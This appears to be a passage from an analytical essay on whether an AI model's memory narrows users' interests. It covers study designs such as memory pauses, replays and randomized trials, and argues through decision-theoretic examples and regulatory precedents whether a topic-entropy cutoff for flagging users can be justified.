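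In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) compared the music people chose themselves with the music Spotify selected for them through playlists and radio. They measured diversity by how much a person's songs differed from that person's average song. The music people chose themselves was almost always more diverse. People who broadened their listening over a year did so by playing more from their own collections and relying less on recommendations.

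Recommendations may have limited the variety of what these listeners heard. People may also use recommendations when they want more of the same, and search for themselves when they want something new. Anderson and colleagues leave the cause open. They also found that the diversity of a person's listening was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.56 between scores a year apart, so much of the difference between people may reflect lasting traits.

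Later work makes self-chosen listening look like a less reliable baseline. In *Follow the guides*, Villermet, Poiroux and colleagues (2021) studied 8,639 subscribers to Deezer, a French streaming service, and distinguished algorithmic recommendations from playlists made by human editors. Subscribers who chose nearly all of their own music repeated songs more than equally active subscribers who used recommendations. This doesn't directly contradict Anderson and colleagues, because repeating songs is different from playing similar ones.

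Villermet and colleagues also point out that a recommended song counts as self-chosen once the listener adds it to a personal playlist. The teacher's question about councillors has the same problem, since he typed it himself but the idea came from an earlier answer.

An analyst could calculate topic entropy separately for the questions that open a conversation and for the suggestions that a person accepts. If the opening questions narrowed first, that would favor specialization or some other cause in the person's life, whereas the assistant would be a more likely cause if the accepted suggestions did. Neither order would be conclusive, because the assistant's earlier answers may have shaped the opening questions.

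Simulations are also inconclusive. Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, found that recommenders based on past behavior made users more alike but barely changed the variety within each person's consumption. In Barlacchi and colleagues' simulation, users who relied more on recommendations ended up with more varied consumption than those who relied less, but variety fell over time at every fixed level of reliance. Since reliance affected the level of variety more than its trend, the recommender may not be the main cause of the fall. The simulated users also return to old favorites when they choose for themselves, which could reduce variety too.

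### When removal leaves the effect in place

An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, shows how a removal test can miss an influence. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed moved their opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but switching it off for people who had been using the algorithmic feed had no comparable effect.

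This is probably because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. Researchers who had only switched the algorithm off might have concluded that it had no political influence. A similar test could miss the assistant's influence on the teacher if its answers had led him to subscribe to a newsletter about immigration.

Other recent audits compare what a platform shows with a baseline:

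- *Twitter before it became X.* *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compares real users' feeds at the same moment with the algorithm on and off. The algorithmic feed concentrated attention on fewer accounts, especially Elon Musk's.
- *X.* *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports 39 percent more toxic content and 32 percent more polarizing content in the algorithmic feed than in the same user's chronological one.
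- *TikTok.* Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 simulated accounts and used cooking as a neutral baseline. TikTok adapted to an interest in cooking much more strongly than to an interest in vaccines, climate change or the flat earth, though not more than to one in American politics.

The TikTok result is a reason not to assume that personalization narrows every topic equally. Gauthier and colleagues' findings imply a weakness in the comparisons with chronological feeds. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, and the algorithm may have influenced which accounts they follow.

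*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a chronological feed lowers engagement on average but raises it in about a third of months. A removal test that lasted one month could therefore get the direction of an effect wrong.

### Replaying questions with and without memory

The simplest test is to ask the assistant a user's real questions again, with memory on and with memory off. MemBubble made this comparison with constructed histories. An analyst could take 30 of the teacher's old questions, ask each one ten times with memory on and ten times with it off, and count how many explanations for the rise in rents the answers mention.

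Tests for narrowing have to repeat the same question within one person's account. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 people paste the same questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts, and also put the questions to the underlying models with no user history. When asked to recommend companies, the models without a history named Tesla 93 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent in people's accounts. The answers were more varied across users, whereas MemBubble found that memory made them less varied for each user. Both can happen at once if, for example, ten people each get a different company but each person gets the same one every time they ask.

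A chat app may differ from the bare model in other ways, such as the instructions its maker adds, so a replay should change only the memory setting.

Specialization would be more likely if memory changed only useful details, such as the programming language in the programmer's answers, and left the range of explanations unchanged. This result wouldn't be conclusive, because a replay keeps the questions fixed, and an assistant without memory might accept the assumption in the teacher's question about councillors just as readily. Even if the answers did change, the replay wouldn't show what the teacher would have asked next.

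### Pausing memory at random

A trial could show what people ask an assistant after its memory is paused. A company would invite users to take part, pause memory for a randomly chosen half of them, and restore it a few months later. Comparing people who turn memory off themselves with everyone else would not work, because those who turn it off may already be more cautious or more curious.

Such a trial is feasible. Suppose people's changes in topic entropy over three months have a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, and the researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting an average difference of 0.1 bits. The number of people they need in each group is:

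n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 / 0.1)² = 392

That is close to the 380 per group that Akbulut and colleagues planned for their five-day trial of chatbot memory. After the first session, users of the memory chatbot reported being less willing to follow its advice than users of the ordinary chatbot, although the memory chatbot had nothing to remember yet. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its instructions for personalizing answers may have been the cause. A test that pauses memory should therefore leave the assistant's other instructions unchanged.

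If topics and viewpoints stayed equally narrow in both groups, benign specialization would be the more likely explanation. But habits that memory helped to form could remain after it is switched off, as the accounts people followed on X did. Researchers could avoid this problem by randomly delaying memory for new users, which would show what happens when it is switched on.

Broader use during a pause can be misleading as well. The programmer might tire of explaining her project and move half of her coding conversations to another product. Code would fall from 70 to 54 percent of her history, and her topic entropy would rise from 1.36 to 1.73 bits, even though she hadn't asked about anything new. The researchers would need to check the number of conversations on each topic as well as each topic's share.

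The trial would give an average effect, which might not apply to the teacher. To test him alone, researchers could turn off the assistant's memory in six randomly chosen months out of twelve. There are 924 ways to choose the six months, so if memory made no difference, the chance that the months without it would be his six most varied is 1 in 924. This test only works if the effects of one month fade before the next begins.

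### Waiting for a better model

If someone narrowed their use of the assistant because it was bad at certain tasks, they should return to those tasks once it improves. Topics broadened after the release of GPT-4o, and phrasing became more varied after GPT-4. Both findings are consistent with this prediction, but neither study could show what the same people would have done without the new model.

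*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) suggests one way to estimate the effect of a new assistant model. It fits a statistical model to data from before a change in Facebook's feed, adjusting for calendar effects and overall activity, and projects what would have happened without the change. The estimated effect is the difference between the projection and the real figures. A company could do the same for each topic in its users' histories, or it could give the new assistant model to a random half of users first and compare the two groups.

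Suppose a new model is much better at health questions but no better at recipes. If a group of users starts asking six health questions a month instead of two, but still asks for two recipes, task fit explains the change better than general excitement about a new product.

Even so, a return to old topics wouldn't prove that the earlier narrowing was harmless. The gardener might come back to health questions after two years in which she should have seen a doctor. A person who doesn't return may be locked in, have a good doctor, or not have heard about the improvement. Telling a random half of users about the improvement would help separate people who didn't know from people who weren't interested.

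### Offering an unfamiliar angle

A more direct test is to offer people something outside their usual range and record whether they accept it. When the teacher asks about rents, the assistant could choose at random between two kinds of offer. It could say that rents also depend on how many homes a town builds and offer to compare his town with others, or it could offer a follow-up that fits his existing view. If he accepted 40 percent of the familiar offers and 35 percent of the unfamiliar ones, he would seem open to other explanations, but not if he accepted only 5 percent of the unfamiliar ones.

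It would also matter whether he raised the new explanation himself a few weeks later. Holtz and colleagues similarly checked parts of the Spotify app that their experiment hadn't changed. Among people who listened there, category entropy was 3.3 percent lower in the personalized group, versus 17.7 percent lower on the home page. Suggestions may therefore affect what people look for on their own, but much less than they affect what people accept on the spot.

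We would expect a specialist to take up useful angles on their own subject and ignore unrelated ones. But the historian might decline an offer to discuss climate and Baltic trade because she rejected that theory years ago, for good reasons. The teacher might accept an offer out of politeness, or to collect arguments he can attack. The offers also change the history, so any later broadening doesn't show what he would have done without them.

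### Looking for the dropped topics elsewhere

Researchers could find out whether people still pursue a dropped topic elsewhere by asking them about specific events, such as what they did the last time they had a health question. Researchers could also ask for histories from other assistants, or have people keep a diary for a few weeks.

If a person's use of the assistant has merely specialized, they should still be pursuing the dropped topics somewhere better suited to them. Harmful narrowing is more likely if they still have the need but no longer do anything about it, as with the gardener if she has no doctor. But a person can also drop a topic everywhere for a good reason, as when someone stops looking into mortgages after buying a house.

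Evidence that a person still follows a topic outside the assistant isn't always reassuring. The teacher may read about immigration in a newspaper that challenges his views, or on a forum where everyone shares them. Researchers would have to ask what he reads as well as how often.

### Why persistence is not lock-in

Suppose researchers pause the assistant's memory of the historian for six months, give her a better model and suggest a dozen new subjects, and she still asks only about Baltic towns. If she is content with her specialty, she has no reason to change. The teacher might respond the same way because he is locked in, so researchers can't tell the two cases apart by persistence alone.

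Staying narrow during a memory pause adds little evidence that a person is locked in. For a rough calculation, suppose half of the people with narrow histories are contented specialists and half are locked in. If 90 percent of the specialists and 95 percent of the locked-in people stay narrow during the pause, then staying narrow raises the probability that a person is locked in from 50 percent to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 percent.

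A test for lock-in has to give the person a good reason to change, such as strong evidence against a belief about their main topic. In an invented example, 70 percent of specialists and 10 percent of locked-in people change their mind or give an answer that deals with the evidence. If the two groups are the same size, someone who does neither has a 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75 percent, chance of being locked in. Even with such a large difference between the groups, a quarter of the people who fail the test are specialists.

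## Whether a threshold on topic entropy can be justified

A company that flags every user whose topic entropy is below a cutoff will bother some people who are doing fine and overlook others who aren't, whether the flag prompts a question to the user or changes how the assistant answers. A company looking for harmful narrowing may still be tempted to use a cutoff, because topic entropy takes a fraction of a second to calculate. Trials and interviews take months, and no company could run them for each of its millions of users.

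### When flagging is worth the mistakes

Whether to flag someone depends on how likely their narrowing is to be harmful and on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability of harm, C_false the cost of flagging a person who is fine, and C_miss the cost of not flagging a person who is being harmed. Flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, while not flagging has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is therefore cheaper when:

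p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, p has to exceed 1/21, or about 4.8 percent, and if it is only 5 times as bad, the threshold rises to 1/6, or about 16.7 percent.

Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 users, or 5 percent, have narrowed in a harmful way. Suppose also that a cutoff on topic entropy flags 60 percent of them (30 people) and 30 percent of the other 950 (285 people). Only about 9.5 percent of the 315 flags are correct, although the cutoff flags harmed users at twice the rate of everyone else. The table gives the total loss under three policies, counting one false alarm as 1.

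| Policy | If a miss costs 20 | If a miss costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 1,000 | 250 |
| Use the cutoff | 685 | 385 |
| Flag everybody | 950 | 950 |

The cutoff is the best of the three policies if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, but it is worse than doing nothing if a miss is 5 times as bad. The cutoff and doing nothing are equally good if a miss is 285/30, or 9.5, times as bad.

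A cutoff may be better than flagging nobody and still be in the wrong place. Suppose 115 of the 315 flagged people have very low entropy and 20 of them are harmed, while the other 200 are just below the cutoff and 10 of them are harmed. Another 20 harmed people are above the cutoff and are not flagged. If each false alarm adds 1 penalty point and each miss adds 10, flagging all 315 gives a total of 485, slightly better than 500 for flagging nobody. Flagging only the 115 lowers the total to 395, because the 200 people near the cutoff have a 5 percent chance of being harmed, which is below the 9.1 percent needed to justify flagging them.

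The calculation also assumes that a flag prevents the harm. If a flag helps only one harmed person in three, the loss the company could have avoided on each miss falls from 20 to about 6.7. That is less than 9.5, so the cutoff would no longer be worth using.

Nobody knows what share of users are harmed either. With the same cutoff, about 2 percent of flags would be right if 1 percent of users were harmed, and 33 percent would be right if 20 percent were. Topic entropy doesn't measure how likely harm is or how bad a wrong decision would be. The programmer and the retired teacher both have 1.36 bits, and that figure doesn't show how bad it would be to leave him alone or to bother her.

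### Where a cutoff could come from

A company could avoid these questions by flagging the 5 percent of users with the lowest topic entropy, but it would flag 5 percent whether all users were harmed or none were, and even if everyone's effective number of topics doubled. The historian would be on the list every month, along with many people who don't chat much, since small samples lower entropy. A percentile is more useful for choosing whom to study. With 500 interviews, researchers could compare 250 users from the lowest 5 percent with 250 from everyone else.

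Another option is to compare people with their own past. Steck (2018), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, proposed this standard for recommender systems. If someone has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films, about 70 percent of their recommendations should be romances and 30 percent action films. Steck was concerned that a system built only for accuracy could recommend nothing but romances, because a romance is always the safer guess. He proposed reordering the recommendations to bring their proportions closer to those in the person's viewing history.

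*Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) explains when such a list is also the best one for the viewer. If the viewer watches every film on the list, a list of romances has the highest expected value. If they watch only one, a mixture can be better, because they may want an action film tonight and an extra romance would add little. Suppose the best of k films in the right genre is worth about ln k to the viewer. With ten places on the list, the best number of romances is the k that maximizes:

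0.7 ln k + 0.3 ln(10 − k)

This happens when 0.7/k = 0.3/(10 − k), which gives k = 7, the same proportion as in the viewer's past.

An assistant could use the same standard for the follow-up questions it suggests. Seven out of ten suggestions would be about immigration if they matched the teacher's recent history, but only one or two would be if they matched his first month. A later survey, also called *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), points out that older preferences may no longer be relevant, so someone has to decide which part of the past counts. The programmer's first month is a poor standard because she was trying things out, and so is the teacher's last month, because it may already reflect the assistant's influence.

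Comparing people with their past can also flag changes that aren't narrowing. Suppose someone goes from 70 percent code and 10 percent each for gardening, travel and letters to 70 percent gardening and 10 percent for each of the others. Their topic entropy stays at 1.36 bits. But a common measure of the difference between two sets of shares, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, shows a large change. If p is a topic's old share and q its new one, the divergence is:

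Σ q log₂(q/p) = 0.7 × log₂ 7 − 0.1 × log₂ 7 ≈ 1.68 bits

The teacher's divergence from his eight equal topics is 1.64 bits. A cutoff on this measure could flag a person who took up gardening but not the teacher.

A company could instead limit the gap between a person's topic entropy and a counterfactual baseline, such as an estimate of what it would have been without the assistant's memory. This would separate the assistant's influence from the person's own choices, but it wouldn't distinguish harm from benefit. The man who told his assistant never to discuss football odds would have a large gap, and the gardener who gave up on health questions would have none. The gap is more useful for judging a product than a person. If a randomized trial found that a new memory feature lowered users' topic entropy by 0.1 bits on average, the company could require evidence of a benefit before releasing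 it. The company wouldn't have to flag individual users, but it would still need a reason to set the threshold at 0.1 bits instead of 0.2.

A measured link between topic entropy and a bad outcome would be a better basis, because it would supply the probability in the decision rule. Researchers would measure people's topic entropy one year and judge the next year whether they were worse off. Suppose 4 percent of people above 2 bits were harmed, 6 percent of those between 1 and 2 bits, and 12 percent of those below 1 bit. If a miss were 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should flag people whose probability of harm exceeds 9.1 percent, so the cutoff would be 1 bit. If a miss were 20 times as bad, the cutoff would rise to 2 bits. No one has done such a study, and the results might not be this neat.

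Finally, users could choose a level themselves. Someone might ask the assistant to tell them whenever more than half of a month's conversations are about work. The person who would suffer from both kinds of mistake then decides how to weigh them, and can change the level if the reminders become annoying. This basis is the easiest to defend, but it would help few of the people who worry researchers most. The teacher doesn't think he has a problem, so he would probably never set a level. If the company set a default level for him, it would again be choosing a cutoff for other people.

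### Cutoffs for diets, mergers and broadcasters

Public agencies use cutoffs on diversity and concentration in other fields. Of these, the Minimum Dietary Diversity for Women comes closest to having a measured link with harm. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) launched it with partners in 2015. FAO's *SDG indicator metadata* (2025) defines it as the percentage of women aged 15 to 49 who ate foods from at least five of ten groups, such as pulses and eggs, in the previous 24 hours. Surveys have collected the indicator in more than 85 countries, according to FAO's *Minimum Dietary Diversity for Women (MDD-W)*.

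The threshold of five food groups comes from comparing how many groups women ate with their estimated intake of 11 micronutrients, such as iron and vitamin A. In *Defining a Dichotomous Indicator for Population-Level Assessment of Dietary Diversity* (2023), Verger, Eymard-Duvernay and colleagues tested whether it also worked for pregnant women, who need more of many micronutrients. They used six surveys of 4,909 women in rural Bangladesh, Burkina Faso, India and Nepal. For each woman, they estimated the probability that she got enough of each micronutrient, averaged the 11 probabilities, and called her diet adequate if the average was above 0.60.

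The best cutoff varied from four to six groups across the surveys, and five worked best when the researchers combined them. Other studies found that the same cutoff made very different mistakes:

| Study | Women studied | Adequate diets that met the minimum | Inadequate diets that fell below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verger and colleagues | 4,909 pregnant women and girls, four countries | 62% | 81% |
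| Bangladesh | 438 pregnant women | over 90% | 38% |
| Bangladesh | 162 pregnant adolescent girls | over 90% | 35% |
| Ethiopia | 430 breastfeeding women | 25% | 82% |

In Bangladesh, *Dietary Diversity Predicts the Adequacy of Micronutrient Intake in Pregnant Adolescent Girls* found that the five-group minimum classified only about 40 percent of people correctly. In Ethiopia, *Validation of the minimum dietary diversity for women* found that a minimum of three groups worked better than five, though it used a different measure of adequacy. If a cutoff on food groups changes this much between places, a cutoff on topics would probably not transfer easily from students to retired people, or from one assistant to another.

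The minimum is also limited as a test of one woman's diet because only 9.6 percent of the women in the combined surveys had adequate diets. Given the accuracy figures from Verger and colleagues, about 95 percent of the women below the minimum had inadequate diets, but so did about 74 percent of those who met it. The indicator is a way to compare populations, and FAO warns against using it to judge an individual's dietary diversity. A company that flagged users by topic entropy would be judging individuals.

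Verger and colleagues also had to judge which kind of error was worse, which they couldn't have determined from the nutrient data. When they couldn't reduce both kinds, they preferred to find as many inadequate diets as possible, even if this meant missing some adequate ones.

Diet researchers have two further advantages. They know which nutrients people need, whereas no one has a list of subjects everyone should discuss with an assistant. They also ask about everything a woman ate that day, but a history from one assistant covers only what a person brought to that assistant.

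Competition agencies use cutoffs on concentration to decide which mergers to challenge. They square each company's percentage share of a market and add the squares to get the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, or HHI, which is 10,000 when one company has the whole market. The US Department of Justice's *Applying the Merger Guidelines* presumes that a merger is illegal if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. A merger between companies with shares of 20 and 5 percent raises the index by 2 × 20 × 5 = 200.

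These numbers would be far too strict for topics. The programmer and the teacher both go from an index of 1,250 (8 × 12.5²) to 5,200 (70² + 3 × 10²). An index of 1,800 corresponds to about 5.6 equal topics. The ChatGPT users whose donated histories Karnam and colleagues studied averaged at most about 5.5 effective topics, even at their broadest, so a typical donor would count as highly concentrated.

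The merger cutoffs have moved with policy as well as evidence. The 1982 guidelines used 1,800 for the level of concentration and 100 for the change, the 2010 version raised these to 2,500 and 200, and the 2023 version restored the original numbers. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson later kept the 2023 guidelines in effect, partly because constant changes would damage the agencies' credibility. In *Concentration Thresholds for Horizontal Mergers*, Nocke and Whinston (2022) write that the basis for such thresholds "remains unclear". They find good reason to screen mergers by the change in concentration and ignore its level.

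A similar rule for assistants would not flag the historian, who has always asked about the same Baltic towns. It would not distinguish the programmer from the teacher, because both have changed by the same amount. Nocke and Whinston's result rests on how mergers affect prices, so it isn't direct evidence about people's interests.

The merger cutoffs are useful despite these doubts because they only create a presumption, which companies can rebut with evidence that their merger won't reduce competition. The agencies have staff to examine that evidence, and people broadly agree that higher prices harm customers. Even so, the Congressional Research Service (2024) thought it was not yet clear whether courts would give market structure "independent normative significance", that is, treat concentration as bad apart from its economic effects. Anyone who calls low topic entropy harmful in itself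 similarly assumes that narrow interests are bad apart from their effects.

The third precedent was an attempt to measure viewpoints. In 2003, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) created a Diversity Index to decide which newspapers, radio stations and television stations in a city could have the same owner. The FCC called it "consumer-centric" because it used data on where Americans got their news. The index gave television a weight of 33.8 percent, radio 24.9, daily newspapers 20.2, the Internet 12.5 and weekly newspapers 8.6. Each medium's weight was split equally among its outlets. In New York, ABC's one television station contributed 1.45 percent and its four radio stations 1.67 percent. ABC's total of 3.12 percent added 3.12², or about 9.7 points, to the city's score.

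The FCC then calculated how much different mergers would raise the score and decided which to allow. In *Prometheus Radio Project vs. Federal Communications Commission* (2004), a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, sent the resulting limits back to the agency. The court didn't object to limits on ownership, and it wrote that the FCC deserved the most deference when deciding where to draw a line. But it found three faults in how the agency had set these limits.

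The FCC had excluded cable television because it provided little independent local news, yet counted the Internet, which the court thought had the same weakness. It had also given every television station an equal share, which rated a community college's station as more important than the New York Times Company's newspaper and radio station combined. Its limits on ownership were inconsistent too. In a city with five television stations, the FCC allowed one company to own a newspaper, a television station and half the permitted number of radio stations, which raised the score by 393 points, but prohibited it from owning a newspaper and two television stations, which raised the score by only 376.

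A cutoff on topic entropy would have similar faults. It would include recipes requested from one assistant but not those requested from another. Twenty conversations about recipes would count as much as twenty about whether to end a marriage. The cutoff would also flag the historian but not someone who explores only one side of each of eight subjects.

The FCC said that it used the index to inform its judgment, not to replace it, but the court could find nothing else that had influenced the limits. A company that describes its cutoff as only one factor should be able to name the others. The dissenting judge in *Prometheus Radio Project v. Federal Communications Commission* argued that protecting the marketplace of ideas "does not easily lend itself to mathematical certitude", and thought the FCC's work was good enough to approve and improve later. That is a reasonable argument for tolerating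 an imprecise cutoff, but a weaker one for tolerating a badly chosen measure.

### The case for a floor

Supporters of a floor on topic entropy can accept all this and still argue that waiting for proof of lock-in is worse. Lock-in is by definition hard to reverse, so a company's help may come too late if it waits until someone ignores good reasons to change their mind. A fall in topic entropy might give an earlier warning, and a company could detect it without knowing whether the person was already locked in.

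Suppose an early question helps 40 percent of harmed people, but one asked a year later helps only 10 percent. Of the 30 harmed people the cutoff catches in the earlier example, the early question would help 12 and the later one 3, so acting early would help nine more people. If waiting a year would have avoided all 285 false alarms, the company would be asking about 32 unnecessary questions for each additional person it helps. That might be worthwhile if the question takes a few seconds to dismiss.

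A floor can be useful without being exact. In 1963, the US Supreme Court declined to name the smallest market share that would threaten competition but said it was "clear that 30% presents that threat". A company might similarly decide to check on people whose conversations are almost all about one contested subject, without claiming to know where harm begins. Outsiders could examine a published rule more easily than case-by-case decisions by employees or a model.

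The early-warning argument depends on topic entropy falling before lock-in, and no one has shown that it does. A threshold alarm would miss people whose views narrowed while their topics stayed varied, and it would go off for many newcomers who are only settling into their usual topics.

Viewpoint entropy within contested topics would be a more relevant early warning than topic entropy, because it could fall first. But a minimum for viewpoint entropy would also flag people who had read the evidence and settled on an answer.

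### What the diversity is for

Researchers who study news recommendations have argued for years about how much diversity readers need. *Recommenders with a mission* (2020) follows the Council of Europe in treating diversity as a way to promote democratic values, not as a goal in itself. It builds on Natali Helberger's work, which relates diverse recommendations to liberal, participatory, deliberative and critical theories of democracy.

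The four theories would lead to different judgments about the teacher. On a liberal theory, the emphasis is on people's freedom to choose, so he could read as much about immigration as he liked, provided the assistant didn't steer him. On a participatory theory, citizens should know enough to take part in public life, so he would need to hear about the town's other problems before he voted in a council election. On a deliberative theory, people who disagree should reason with each other, so he should meet the best argument that a housing shortage had raised the rents. A critical theorist would ask whether he ever heard from people with little power, including the new arrivals he blames.

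Each theory requires a different measurement. An analyst would look for steering under the liberal theory, coverage of public issues under the participatory theory, opposing arguments under the deliberative theory and marginalized speakers under the critical theory. Topic entropy could help a little in measuring coverage of public issues, but it would count films and recipes as much as schools and roads. It would be almost useless for the other three. A company therefore has to choose a purpose before it can choose a measure, let alone a cutoff.

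*Recommenders with a mission* lets each media company choose the theory that fits its mission. That works reasonably well for newspapers, because readers can choose one whose mission they share. It works less well for a general-purpose assistant that people use to write letters, fix databases and argue about politics. The programmer, for example, has no reason to accept a theory of democracy as the standard for her questions about Python.

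*Diversity in News Recommendations* (2020) also treats diversity as a means to an end. It calls on researchers, regulators and companies to test the long-term effects of diverse recommendations on outcomes such as political knowledge. For assistants, such tests would be the best way to connect a measure of range to something people care about. They might show that hearing two explanations for rising rents improves people's understanding as much as hearing six. A company would then have a reason to set a minimum of two explanations for contested questions, but not a minimum number of topics.

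### Paternalism, privacy and gaming

Even an accurate cutoff could be paternalistic, meaning that the company interferes with people's choices for their own good without their consent. The man who gave up gambling asked for help, but the historian of fourteenth-century trade didn't ask anyone to assess their interests. Neither did a woman who talks mostly about her husband's dementia because she spends her days looking after him. Telling her that her interests had become narrow would be tactless, and she might have no way to broaden them.

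A program to broaden people's topics could also serve as marketing for the company, since a person who asks an assistant about more subjects will probably use it more. The company could remind the gardener to try health questions when she would be better off finding a doctor. If it were serious about her welfare, it would have to accept an answer that sent her elsewhere, even if her topic entropy stayed low.

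Stronger evidence of harm usually requires more private information. A company needs only the share of conversations under each label to calculate topic entropy, and it could replace the labels with numbers. To distinguish the teacher from the historian, it would have to infer what he thinks about immigration and whether he considers objections. In the example with 1,000 users, it would have to infer the opinions of 950 people who were fine to look for the 50 who weren't.

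The company could check opinions only for the 315 people picked out by the topic cutoff, but this would miss 20 of the 50. It could also ask those 315 for permission, analyze their histories on their own devices and delete the labels afterwards. These steps would limit what a hacker, an employer or a government could obtain, but they wouldn't prevent wrong guesses. The debating student who spends a month arguing one side could end up with a stored opinion that isn't hers, and an assistant that used it might start agreeing with that opinion.

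Topic entropy is also easy to game. Suppose the teacher has 100 conversations, split 70, 10, 10 and 10 across four topics, and the company sets a floor of 2 bits. If he starts eleven more conversations, each with one question on a new subject, such as the capital of Peru or how to boil an egg, his topic entropy rises to about 2.03 bits. The questions take a few minutes and put him above the floor, but they don't give him another explanation for the rents.

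Most users would have little reason to inflate their topic entropy, but the company might. If managers or regulators judged an assistant by how many users stayed above the threshold, the company could have it end every answer about immigration by offering a recipe. FAO's questionnaire partly guards against trivial variety by leaving out foods that people usually eat in amounts under 15 grams. An analyst could similarly ignore topics with fewer than three conversations, but the assistant could get around that rule by offering three recipes. A test of whether people could explain the best argument against their own view would be harder to fake.

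### Asking a question or changing the answers

How accurate a flag has to be depends on what the company does with it. Suppose it sends a short private message: "Most of your conversations this spring were about immigration. Is that how you want to use the assistant?" If a false alarm wastes a minute and a miss does as much harm as losing an hour, a message that always helped would be worth sending when the probability of harm exceeded 1/61, or about 1.6 percent. The flags in the example are right 9.5 percent of the time, so the message would be justified even if it helped only about one harmed person in six.

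Changing the answers is much riskier. If the company turned off the programmer's memory, she might spend two extra hours a month explaining her project. With a break-even ratio of 9.5, the change would have to save each harmed person the equivalent of at least 19 hours a month to be worthwhile. The programmer might also never find out why the assistant had become worse. If the company quietly added opposing views to the teacher's answers, he could later discover this and take it as proof that others were trying to manipulate him.

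Asking flagged people whether they want to change how they use the assistant can also help the company identify who is being harmed. Suppose half of the harmed people say yes, but only 5 percent of the others do. Of the 315 people flagged, about 15 harmed people and 14 others would say yes. The probability of harm among them is about 51 percent, compared with 9.5 percent among everyone flagged, and they have consented to a change. The company could offer them different suggestions, a pause in memory or a reminder next month.

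The 15 harmed people who said no might include the teacher and some of those most at risk of lock-in. But overriding their answer would mean treating low topic entropy and a refusal as proof of a problem, although 271 others who said no were fine. Only about 5 percent of those who said no were harmed, which is no higher than the rate among users in general.

The company can still help the teacher without flagging him. It can record the assistant's objections in its memory notes along with the user's claims, and have the assistant repeat an important qualifier, such as "probably", when a later question leaves it out. These changes would make answers more accurate for everyone, including the programmer, so the company wouldn't need to know whose history had narrowed.
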